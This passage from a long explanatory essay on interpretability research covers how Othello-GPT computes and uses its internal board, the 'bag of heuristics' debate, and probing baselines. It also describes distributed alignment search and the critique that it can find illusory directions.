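Colour is harder to compute, because it depends on every capture so far. Nanda measured how much each part of the model contributed to the colour readings for one position. The MLPs added almost nothing for most squares, but a great deal for a stripe of central squares that the opponent had just captured. Nanda tentatively suggested that MLPs compute captures and attention heads collect this information from earlier moves. Nanda and colleagues also found heads that attend only to the current player's moves, or only to the opponent's.

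They also found a direction for each square that records whether the latest move flipped the disc there. From layer 3 onwards, a linear probe for it scored about 95% or more on F1, a measure that penalises both missed flips and false alarms. To test whether the model uses this value, they picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted its direction. Errors measured against the board without that flip fell from 1.686 to 0.486. This edit worked less completely than editing the board itself, but it shows that the front half has intermediate values of its own.

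### A reader: neuron L5N1393

To find readers of the board, Nanda compared the probe's directions with the input weights of later neurons, first combining the three directions for each square into two:

- colour = mine − theirs
- empty = blank − ½(mine + theirs)

If a neuron's input weights have a large cosine similarity with the vector for a fact about a square, the neuron's input depends on that fact.

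The neuron Nanda studied most closely was L5N1393 (neuron 1393 in layer 5), which was found before the probe. Nanda took the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one, which turned the square C0 from a legal move into an illegal one. (Nanda numbers squares from 0, so C0, D1 and E2 are neighbours on a diagonal.) Nanda then used activation patching to find which components carried the difference. Copying the value of L5N1393 alone from the original run into the altered one restored 75% of the lost score for C0.

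But when Nanda patched in the opposite direction, copying neurons one at a time from the altered run into the original, no single neuron turned out to be necessary. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues trained the model with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each training step and so encourages it to learn backup routes.

Nanda next looked at the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, where the neuron was most active. In every one, D1 held a piece belonging to the opponent and E2 held a piece belonging to the player about to move. D1 was white and E2 black in some positions and the reverse in others, depending on whose turn it was. This suggested the labels "mine" and "theirs", and a probe trained with those labels worked on the first serious attempt.

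The probe provided an independent check on neuron L5N1393. The neuron's input weights matched three facts: C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. These facts make C0 a legal move, because a disc there would enclose D1. The neuron's output weights strongly raise the score for C0. On this reading, a single neuron uses three entries from the board to identify one legal move, and we can understand this step without knowing how the earlier layers computed those entries.

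Further checks showed that the board directions accounted for 64% of the neuron's input weights. A random vector would have about 25% of its squared length in a 128-dimensional part of a 512-dimensional space, so 64% is well above chance, but it leaves a substantial part of the input unexplained. The figure may also be too high, because Nanda hadn't made the directions perpendicular and some of the overlap may have been counted twice.

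Another problem is that the output weights also slightly raise the score for D1, which makes no sense for a neuron that responds when D1 is occupied.

Finally, Nanda plotted the neuron's activity separately for positions with and without the three-square pattern. Nearly all the high values came from positions with the pattern, but many other positions with the pattern gave negative values. The pattern therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for strong activity. Nanda suspected that the neuron responds to something more specific, but left the question open. The weights showed three squares that matter to the neuron, but not its full rule.

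### Rules for half a layer

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of analysis in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the game. The questions could be about the state of any square, the square last played, or the discs that move flipped. Each path through the tree that ends in high activity is a rule, such as "C0 is empty and D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", and the neuron's full description joins these rules with "or".

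In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Layers 5 and 6 had the most neurons above this threshold. Trees that used the probe's readings instead of the true board did about equally well, as expected if these neurons read the board from the residual stream.

The limit of four questions probably excludes some neurons that follow longer rules. A move that encloses one disc involves three squares, but a move that encloses three discs involves five (one empty, three theirs and one mine). Singh and colleagues acknowledge that trees of this depth may miss a rule with five conditions. The other 1,135 neurons may therefore include some that read the board using longer rules, as well as some that follow no compact rule.

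A good fit doesn't prove that the model depends on the rule, so the researchers replaced the well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, a whole layer or several layers at a time. Legal-move accuracy remained high, but it dropped sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6, when they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average activity.

Singh and colleagues ran a finer test of whether each neuron supports the particular pattern in its rule. For every playable square, they chose two three-square patterns that would make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They randomly made one the target and the other the control. They then set to zero all the neurons whose rules matched the target, and compared positions where only the target pattern was present with positions where only the control was.

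| Effect on the square's probability | All 60 squares, target | All 60 squares, control | 48 outer squares, target | 48 outer squares, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Positions where it fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Positions where it fell below 5% | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Positions where it fell below 1% | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

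On the 48 outer squares, the largest falls in probability were about ten times as common for the target pattern as for the control, so the neurons do help the model recognise the patterns in their rules. The contrast was weaker on the 12 squares next to the centre, where the computation seems to be more widely shared among neurons. Even on the outer squares, the probability stayed above a tenth of its original value in about two-thirds of the target positions, so the model usually had some other way of recognising the move when every matching neuron was set to zero. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other prediction mechanisms.

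The model may keep a second copy of the board that other components read. To look for one, Singh and colleagues removed a square's probe directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance level for three labels. They take this as evidence that the board representation is unique. The 33% figure is puzzling, because a new probe should at least learn to always answer "empty", which was right 53% of the time in Li and colleagues' data. The test also covers only linear copies, so it does not rule out a nonlinear copy or a route that works from the list of moves without using the board.

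### Where the two halves overlap

Othello-GPT roughly computes the board in layers 0 to 4 and uses it to choose legal moves in layers 5 and 6, though there is no sharp boundary between the two stages.

Edits at a single layer show some of the overlap. Nanda's first edits flipped a disc by reversing the colour reading after layer 4. If u is the unit direction for the square's colour, the edit was

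x′ = x − (1 + s)(u·x)u

which replaces the reading u·x with −s times its old value. With s = 1 this worked well on the first position. On others the result depended on s, and in one case the edit only worked after layer 3. Flipping two discs together had a weaker effect. Nanda, who regarded these case studies as the least rigorous part of the work, inferred that the model spreads the computation over adjacent layers. Some components may already use a nearly finished board while others are still completing it.

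Nanda and colleagues later systematically varied which layers they edited, and found that the predictions changed only when they edited enough of them. They suggest that information about the old board, written by earlier layers, may remain in the stream for later components to use, or that later layers may undo the edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), which edited one layer at a time, also found an effect only at certain layers, and places the point where the model develops and uses the board about halfway through.

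The model also starts to form its predicted moves before it has finished computing the board. Nanda and colleagues applied the model's final output map to the residual stream at earlier layers. The top-scoring move was legal 78.5% of the time at layer 1 and 92.1% of the time at layer 4.

The researchers then compared, for each position, the first layer at which the probe identified all 64 squares correctly with the first layer at which the output map ranked all the legal moves above the illegal ones. Early in the game, the board was usually correct at an earlier layer than the moves. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Because the model may not need the entire board, the researchers repeated the comparison with 90% of the squares and then with only those squares that make the current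 moves legal, and they found the same pattern.

This may be because the model uses a shortcut late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. It could then predict well from which squares are empty and a few simple facts about the squares around them. If so, the board representation fails the bypass test in these positions, because information also reaches the output by another route.

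Edits to the board still worked, however, reducing the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112 in positions after move 30. In the earlier network that ran two methods side by side, the second method could keep the answer at "yes" after an edit to the sum, but in Othello-GPT the shortcut rarely overrides the edited board. This fits one of Nanda and colleagues' hypotheses, that simple circuits in the early layers produce a first draft of the legal moves and later layers revise it using the board.

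The correlated features described in the previous section also blur the boundary by affecting the probe's directions. For example, a corner can only be filled if at least one of its neighbours is, so a probe for the corner may include the neighbours' directions. The colour and emptiness of a square are also linked, since colour only matters when the square is filled. Nanda pointed out that training therefore doesn't force a probe's colour direction to be perpendicular to its "empty" direction.

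The clearest example of this problem came from layer 4. Nanda compared the output weights of its most active neurons with the probe's directions, and each neuron seemed to write that one particular square was empty. But the first layer's attention heads have already computed which squares are empty, so computing it again in layer 4 would be redundant.

The explanation is that Nanda trained the probe on the residual stream after layer 6, which already contains high scores for the legal moves. Legal squares are always empty, so the probe had apparently learned to treat a high score as a sign of emptiness, and its "empty" directions pointed partly along the model's output directions. The layer-4 neurons matched the output directions even better, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9. They were most likely raising the scores of legal moves, which would mean that they use the board state rather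 than compute it.

Nanda also considered a less troubling interpretation. Only empty squares can be legal moves, so the model might benefit from having "empty" contribute directly to a square's score, which would make the two directions overlap. A probe trained just after the first attention heads could help decide between the two interpretations, because emptiness is already 98.9% readable there and the later layers have not yet added their scores for legal moves.

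## The case that there is no clean split

Othello-GPT's early layers compute the state of the board without the loop a programmer would write. In 2024, researchers traced parts of this computation neuron by neuron and concluded that the model had most likely learned a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of separate rules that each apply to a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. If they are right, there may be no cleaner modules inside the front half, and the boundary between the two halves may be only approximate.

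### A board built from local rules

The tidiest part of the computation records which squares are empty. When someone has just played on a square, the move's token vector and a neuron in layer 0 that responds to that move both mark the square as filled. Attention heads supply the earlier moves. Head 2 in layer 0 carries the move from one turn ago, and head 3 carries the move from two turns ago. The researchers assumed that other heads cover older moves but did not check. They found this circuit active across the 50 games they examined.

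The colour of a disc is much messier. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, one of the group's working notes, follows a single rule in detail, involving the edge square A4 and the squares directly below it, B4, C4 and D4. In one game, the probe failed to identify the owner of C4 after layer 0 but gave the correct answer, "theirs", after layer 1. About 37% of the change came from one neuron, L1N421, whose output marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

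L1N421 activates when someone plays A4. This is a reasonable sign that B4 and C4 are now "theirs", meaning that they belong to the opponent of the player to move next, because a move at A4 often captures discs in the column below for the player who just moved. But the move can instead capture along the edge or a diagonal and leave the column unchanged. In 13 of the 50 games, B4 or C4 did not become "theirs" after the move at A4.

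In six of those games, one of the two squares was empty, and L1N421 stayed off. In the other seven, at least one held a disc belonging to the player about to move, and the neuron became active anyway, pushing the board towards the wrong answer. Later layers corrected the error. The probe settled on the right owner after layer 1 in one game, after layer 3 in four games and after layer 4 in two. The neuron therefore seems to mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" if the latest move is A4 and both B4 and C4 are filled.

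The check on B4 uses two suppression steps. Neuron L0N377 suppresses L1N421, and three attention heads suppress L0N377 if B4 occurs earlier in the list of moves. So L1N421 can become active only after someone has played B4. The rule does not carry over to other parts of the board, and it explains only 20–25% of the change in the reading for C4 even in the game where the researchers found it. Across many positions, the readings for individual squares rose and fell between layers 0 and 4, as expected if the model adds up many rules that are right most of the time.

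The group also studied how the model chooses moves. The board has 1,036 line patterns that make a move legal. They treated each MLP neuron as a detector that is on above some threshold. They found 610 neurons that each identified a set of patterns for one move with an F1 score above 0.99 over 60,000 positions.

Neurons of this kind in layers 4, 5 and 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns. When the researchers accepted any neuron with an F1 score above 0.9, coverage rose to 90.6%, close to the maximum of 92.7%. At most 960 of the 1,036 patterns can occur in a game, because the other 76 are for moves onto the four central squares, which are never empty.

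Removing these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the neuron's move by an average of 1.5%, while removing them in layer 7 raised it by an average of 15%. The researchers' explanation is that the model does best when it gives every legal move the same probability, so the last layer may reduce the probability of moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly. A neuron that detects a legal move almost perfectly may therefore lower that move's probability, and its F1 score doesn't show whether it raises or lowers it.

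Some other neurons respond to the number of moves played so far, whatever those moves were. Such a neuron could help the model, since corners are never legal in the first few moves and are more often legal later. It would also affect the output without going through the model's representation of the board.

The model can still have an interface, with many separate rules writing to one board representation and many others reading from it. L1N421 writes along the same directions that the probe reads, and a neuron in layer 5 can use "B4 is theirs" whichever rule supplied it. But the study undermines the hope that each half will be simple to describe, and the idea that the board is finished before anything uses it. In the seven games where the A4 rule misfired, a component that read the board in layer 2 would often have received the wrong owner for B4 or C4.

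### Why the model cannot update one board

A transformer could not run the programmer's loop even if training favoured it. Suppose layer 3 contained a self-contained flip calculator, which took the finished board from the previous move, worked out the captures and wrote the new board. The board for move 20 would then exist only after layer 3. The calculator would need that board as an input for move 21, but layer 3's attention heads can read the vectors for earlier moves only as they stood on entering layer 3.

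Move 21 would need a second copy of the calculator in layer 4, move 22 a third copy in layer 5, and so on. With eight layers, the model could follow at most eight moves in this way. A commenter on the 2024 study concluded that the values the model takes from earlier moves must be only partly computed. A rule that is usually right, such as the A4 rule, supplies such a value.

The same commenter doubted that a more general rule would save many weights. A transformer's architecture applies the same weights at every move in the list, but not at every square of the board. A general capture rule would therefore need a separate copy everywhere it applies, and it's not obvious that these copies would use fewer weights than a list of specific rules.

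A 2025 bachelor's thesis suggests how the model works within these limits. Most attention heads attend mainly to one player's moves, as Nanda and colleagues had found for some of them. Their attention hardly varies from game to game, and they typically give less weight to older moves. The thesis proposes that these heads copy each disc's colour from the partly finished boards at earlier moves, with extra weight on moves that flipped the disc. Averaging over about ten earlier boards could also correct some of the errors in each.

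In one example, the attention heads in layer 1 changed the reading for the square D3 from "theirs" to "mine", apparently because a move three turns earlier had flipped the disc. The new reading gave the disc's owner before the latest move. A neuron in the same layer's MLP, L1N1411, then recorded that the latest move had flipped the disc again.

The student measured how much copying explains by reducing the heads' input to a few directions (whether each disc has just flipped, whose it is, and the average vector) and comparing the resulting colours with those from the full attention layer. The colours matched on 81.8% of filled squares over 64,000 games, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. The student calls the circuit a rough approximation of what the heads do.

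The next hypothesis, that single neurons then flip the captured discs, failed. The neuron L1N1411 seemed to respond to one kind of capture, in which a new disc on H7, G6 or F5 encloses a diagonal line ending at C2. The student wrote a family of such rules, each defined by the disc at the far end, the direction of the line and the number of discs to flip. For each rule, the student identified the neurons that were clearly more active when the rule applied, and replaced the activations of all other neurons in the layer with their averages.

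If the hypothesis were right, the remaining neurons would still have flipped the correct discs. But they did no better than when the student replaced every neuron, except in later layers, where the procedure left many neurons untouched. This is only mild evidence against the claim that individual neurons carry out readable rules, because the test covered one family of rules, and the student had checked only one example thoroughly and could not rule out a bug. The result doesn't support the case for clean modules either, since the flips presumably depend on many neurons together.

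In another experiment from the thesis, the MLP in the last layer, layer 7, received only the residual stream from after layer 0 plus the output of layer 7's attention heads. Unexpectedly, the top prediction was illegal only 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% for the intact model. Most of what the final MLP needs therefore arrives through attention, which can draw on earlier moves as well as the latest one. A cut through the residual stream at the latest move alone could miss some of that information.

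### When a heap of rules is an algorithm

Another commenter on the 2024 study argued that any fast parallel computation tends to look like a heap of rules. The commenter's example was a textbook circuit for adding binary numbers. People add from right to left, carrying as they go, but a circuit with only a few layers can't perform that many steps in sequence. It has to compute every carry at once, by the rule that a column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right contains two 1s and every column in between contains at least one 1.

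For two eight-digit numbers, this takes 36 separate checks, one for each pairing of a column where a carry starts with a column that receives it. Someone inspecting the circuit gate by gate would find 36 local rules and no sign of carrying.

Complexity theory can distinguish such a circuit from an arbitrary collection of rules. A family of circuits, one for each input size, is uniform if a single program can generate them all. The 36 checks all follow from one sentence, so together they are an algorithm written out in parallel. If a short description could also generate Othello-GPT's rules, they would be an algorithm in the same sense.

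This works well for the back half of the model. One rule of Othello generates all 1,036 legal-move patterns, so a set of neurons that detects them is roughly that rule in parallel form. It works less well for the front half, because a correct list of captures would not contain the A4 rule, which is sometimes wrong. The rules and their corrections might still have a short description when taken together, but the commenter did not offer one and left open whether gradient descent is biased toward rule sets that have one.

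### Boards with the same legal moves

If the model summarizes a game as a board, it should allow the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and different continuations after lists that lead to different boards. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested both requirements in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They used continuations many moves long, because a model can predict the next move well while ignoring the state of the game. For example, in a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a program that always gives the seven columns equal probability is right about the legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

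Othello-GPT scored 0.98 out of 1 for treating lists alike when they reach the same board, and 0.99 and 1.00 on two measures of telling different boards apart. A second model, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games instead of random ones, scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same three measures. The study's figures count against only the championship model, though later papers have cited it as evidence that Othello-GPT's board is fragile.

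The study's main example, a transformer trained on random walks through Manhattan, illustrates the problem better. A linear probe identified the current intersection from the model's representations 99% of the time. Yet for half of the pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model allowed different continuations. So the model's predictions can depend on the route taken even when a linear probe can read the current state almost perfectly. The exact share depends on a cut-off, since a continuation counts as allowed only if the model gives each step a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as sensitive.

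A different experiment gives evidence that models confuse boards with the same legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, labelled each Othello board 0 or 1 at random, trained a 12-layer Othello transformer a little further on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its answers for other positions. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the model bases its answers on the board, its answers for two different boards should be unrelated. On a scale from 0 (not distinguished at all) to 1 (fully distinguished), pairs of boards with different legal moves scored 0.625, and pairs of different boards with the same legal moves scored 0.458. Four other architectures showed the same pattern.

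This suggests that the model's summary of a game may be coarser than the board, and closer to a list of legal moves. But that is less certain because, in the same study, a transformer with no previous training distinguished boards better than the trained one (0.843 against 0.624 over all pairs) and was about as consistent when different move orders led to the same board. The scores therefore can't measure only what the model has learned about the game.

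In the other result, previous training on Othello helped a great deal when the new task depended on the whole board. The trained transformer predicted which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Legal moves alone don't determine who has more discs, so the trained model must have had other information to build on. The bias towards legal moves might also come from the last layers, where scores for legal moves dominate, even if the middle layers represent the complete board.

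### What training rewards

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain why a model might represent some squares better than others. They count a filled square as useful at a given move if changing its owner would change the set of legal moves. The owner of any other filled square does not affect the next prediction, so it is puzzling that a model trained only to predict the next move represents it at all.

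Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which gives the direction that reduces the prediction error fastest. For the residual stream at one position i and one layer, Rofin and colleagues split the gradient into three parts. Let L_j be the error of the prediction made at position j, and let B_j be the same error when a block stops the gradient from passing through the chosen vector. Then:

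- direct = ∇L_i − ∇B_i
- pre-cached = the sum of (∇L_j − ∇B_j) over all positions j other than i
- shared = the sum of ∇B_j over all positions

The direct part comes from the vector's effect on the next prediction. The pre-cached part comes from its effect on later predictions, through attention heads that can read it. The shared part does not pass through the vector but still affects the vector, because the model uses the same weights at every position. A computation the model learns because it helps at move 30 will also run at move 10. The three parts add up to the whole gradient.

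The researchers trained an Othello model and fitted linear probes to it. They then trained it again from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, and measured how far each part of the gradient moved the probes' readings towards their final values. These are the 95% confidence intervals for the totals over training:

| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
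|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part helps the model represent squares that affect the next move, but has no clear effect on the other squares. The model learns those less well, through the pre-cached and shared parts. Probes read the squares that affect the next move more accurately at every layer, and the gap widened with depth. When the researchers blocked the pre-cached part during training, training was less stable, and the resulting model predicted moves less well and had a much poorer representation of the board.

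These figures come from a single training run of a six-layer model, and cover only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. If they hold more widely, they complicate the picture of a front half that computes the board and a back half that uses it. The model computes part of the board at move 20 for use at later moves, which fits the thesis's proposal that heads copy colours from earlier boards. The residual stream at move 20 is then an input both to the components that choose the next move and to those that build the board at move 21, and the two groups may require different information from it.

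### Two networks that draw the same skull

The evidence so far mostly concerns one game, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce tangled networks in general. They call the result a fractured entangled representation, fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because behaviours that should be independent affect each other. Their example is GPT-3, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials but got the total wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese.

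Their main experiment compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture. The same procedure turns any neuron's activity into a picture, so a researcher can see everything the neuron does.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm changed the underlying networks. Kumar and colleagues trained the second, which has the same architecture, from random weights by gradient descent to reproduce the first network's picture. The two outputs look identical.

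In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides don't match until the output layer, and the intermediate neurons show irregular patchworks. Changing some single weights in the evolved network opens the mouth or closes one eye and leaves the rest of the skull intact, whereas changing any single weight in the trained network distorts the picture in a meaningless way.

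Kumar and colleagues tested the objection that the trained network may contain the same clean features along directions that don't line up with single neurons. They looked for such directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and also changed the weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, and the evolved one still changed in orderly ways.

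Generalising from this experiment to large models is harder to justify. Each network learned a single picture, so nothing in training rewarded a representation of symmetry that would work for other skulls. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might unify the two sides. They also report that GPT-4 no longer makes GPT-3's counting error, but point out that better coverage could hide the same fracture. The networks being compared also differ in more than their training algorithm. People chose the evolved pictures over many generations and tend to like symmetry, and when other researchers ran the evolutionary algorithm with a fixed target picture, it produced bloated networks too. Kumar and colleagues cite the Othello heuristics in support of their hypothesis, so those results should not count twice.

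Gradient descent can avoid fracture. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and rewarded the first network for being easy to compress as well as for doing its task. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular neurons. The method also helped a transformer learn division modulo 97. Such models often memorise their training examples long before they can answer new questions. With the extra reward, the transformer reached 99% accuracy on new questions in about a twelfth of the steps needed with only weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The model trained with only weight decay eventually reached the same accuracy, and its neurons also developed highly regular patterns, so ordinary training can find a regular solution when the task has one and training lasts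 long enough.

### Where the two views make different predictions

Both views are consistent with the claims that a probe can read the board from the model's activations, that editing this representation changes the predicted moves, and that the computation on each side of the proposed split uses many local rules. The views imply different results for further experiments.

One test, the bypass test, compares the model's predictions for two games that reach the same board through different sequences of moves. If the board is an interface, the predicted moves should stay the same. If the model also relies on shortcuts, such as neurons that track the move number, the predictions should change with the history. A more accurate probe of the board can't settle this, because Darade and Thorat's probe read a quotient that their models did not pass on by the expected route.

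The views also differ on timing. With a clean split, each value is complete at some depth, and the components that use it come later. If the computation is tangled, some components use a value while others are still correcting it, so editing the value at any one layer should work only partly.

Another test is to edit a value in a model that does many tasks. If several behaviours depend on one shared value, a single edit should change all of them to match the new value. If the value is fractured, the edit should change some behaviours and miss others. For example, it might change how the model counts pencils but not how it counts chickens.

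The views also differ on what a researcher would find when searching without a particular variable in mind. If interfaces are common, there should be places in the network where a few numbers carry most of the influence of early components on later ones. If interfaces are rare, that influence should be spread over so many paths that any short list of variables leaves much of the model's behaviour unexplained.

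## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations with 99% accuracy, and editing the board in those activations changes the moves the model predicts. Without the edits, the accuracy would leave open two less interesting explanations. The board might be easy to guess from the list of moves, so a probe could recover much of it from almost any activations that preserve the list. Or the model might compute the board and never use it. A baseline shows how much of a probe's accuracy was easy to achieve. Only an intervention can show that the model uses what the probe reads, and interventions can also mislead.

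### What a probe score is worth

*How High Is 0.6?* proposes judging a probe against two reference points. The floor is the best score a predictor can reach from a restricted description of the input, which the researcher chooses in advance. The ceiling is the best score possible from the complete input. The probe's normalised score is

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.8 has recovered half of the possible improvement over the floor. A probe that scores at or below the floor gives no evidence that the model computes anything beyond the simple description.

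In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The floor came from a predictor that was given, for each square, whether anyone had played there, which player did, and how many moves ago, but not whether the disc had since changed colour. This predictor labelled about 80% of squares correctly, compared with 46% for chance.

| Labels | Type of probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Normalised score |
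|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 80% | 74% | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 80% | 89% | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 81% | 99% | 0.92 |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a board without captures, though it does fairly well compared with chance. The probe for "mine" and "theirs" recovers nearly everything that captures add. When a linear probe was given both the model's activations and the no-capture board, the activations added 18 percentage points over the board alone for "mine" and "theirs", but nothing for black and white.

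These results depend on the choice of floor. The floor falls to 62% if its only inputs are the move number and the square's position, and the same linear probe for black and white then appears to recover a third of the available information. A floor that roughly approximated captures would be higher than 80% and would lower every score in the table.

The method supports some published results on language models and undermines others. Linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 predict the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.88 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.91 for the 70-billion-parameter one, while fragments of the place names alone give 0.61. For places within New York City, the probes give 0.22 and 0.36 and the name fragments give 0.33, so those probes may be picking up little more than borough names and street numbers. Probes for a user's age, gender, education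 and social status scored 94–98%, but a simple classifier working from the wording of the conversations scored 92–98%. Probes for truth, trained on comparisons between numbers, classified statements about Spanish–English translation with 97% accuracy, while a predictor trained on the wording of the same comparisons got 49%.

An untrained network is another useful baseline, because the architecture may make a value readable before the model has learned anything. Darade and Thorat reran their probes on networks with the same architecture and random initial weights, and could still read much of the quotient N/B^D at the token for D. Training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one at that token. The trained score of R² = 0.96 is therefore weaker evidence of a learned computation than it seemed from comparison with a linear fit to the three input numbers,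 which explained only half of the quotient's variance.

None of these comparisons tests whether the model uses the value.

### Swapping one direction between two runs

Activation patching tests whether the model uses a value, but patching a whole vector changes every value the vector holds. Patching single neurons can also fail, because a value may be spread over many of them. In the small network that adds two digits, neither neuron holds the sum on its own. The sum lies along the direction (1, 1), so an experimenter has to swap the component along that direction and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

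Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds such directions by training. It works as follows.

1. The researcher writes down a causal model, which is a small algorithm with named intermediate variables.
2. The researcher picks a layer, and decides how many dimensions k the variable should occupy there.
3. A rotation R turns the activations h into new coordinates Rh. The first k coordinates in the run on one input are replaced with those from a donor run, the inverse rotation turns the result back into ordinary activations, and the network finishes its run.
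4. The causal model undergoes the same swap, which gives the answer that the network ought to produce. Gradient descent adjusts R to make the network produce it as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. On new pairs of inputs, the researcher counts how often the network and the causal model agree. This share is the interchange intervention accuracy.

In the adding network, a rotation by 45 degrees is enough. One new coordinate is (h_1 + h_2)/√2, which is proportional to the sum, and the other is proportional to the difference. Swapping the first coordinate reproduces the earlier edit that moved the neurons from (10, 11) to (16, 17).

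A standard test case is a network that receives two pairs of objects and answers yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For (A, A, B, B), both pairs match, so the answer is yes. Suppose the causal model first computes whether the left pair matches, and the donor input is (A, C, D, D), whose left pair does not. Replacing that variable's value with the one from the donor should change the answer to no. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated this experiment on a three-layer network and, like the original study, found that rotations worked well in the earlier layers and much less well in the third.

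*Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory behind the method. It compares a network to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact. A causal model replaces these variables with a few larger ones, and DAS tests whether interventions at the two levels have matching effects.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Because DAS searches for whatever direction produces the desired output, it can find one that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values and combines them:

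h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h_2 + h_3

The output is always x, and the information about x appears to reach it through h_3. The output weight on h_1 is zero. The value h_2 is zero for every input, although changing it would affect the output.

Now take a run on x = 1, where h = (1, 0, 1), and patch in the component along (1, 1, 0) from a run on x = 5, where h = (5, 0, 5). The unit vector in that direction is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs have components 1/√2 and 5/√2 along it, so the patch adds

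(4/√2) v = (2, 2, 0)

and the hidden values become (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the patch had replaced the input. Yet h_3 still holds 1. The difference between the runs came from h_1, which has no effect on the output, and the patch transferred it to h_2, which normally carries no information. Patching h_1 alone or h_2 alone would have left the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. According to the earlier study of the circuit for this task, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal and attend to the other name. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the signal at the last token in two places between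 these two groups of heads, the neurons of the layer-8 MLP and the residual stream just after that layer.

The researchers measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. A reduction of 100% would make the names equally likely on average, and a larger one would favour the wrong name. They then removed the part of each direction that the next step cannot read. For the MLP, this is the part that its output weights map to zero, and for the residual stream, it is the part that has no effect on the three main heads that read the signal.

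| Patch | Reduction in score gap | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, readable part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction from DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, readable part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its unreadable part is removed, and patching the entire MLP does not help. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the reading heads are most sensitive to, which the researchers had worked out separately.

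MLPs are vulnerable to false directions because they have many more neurons than outputs. This one feeds 3,072 neurons into 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on anything later. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction among its neurons, and its effect was even stronger. The residual stream is safer because every earlier contribution at that token passes through it. The MLPs most likely to contain a false direction sit between the components that write a value and those that read it, where anyone looking for an interface would search.

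### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, objected to that description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the effect results from how networks represent information, and that the test for it can also reject good directions.

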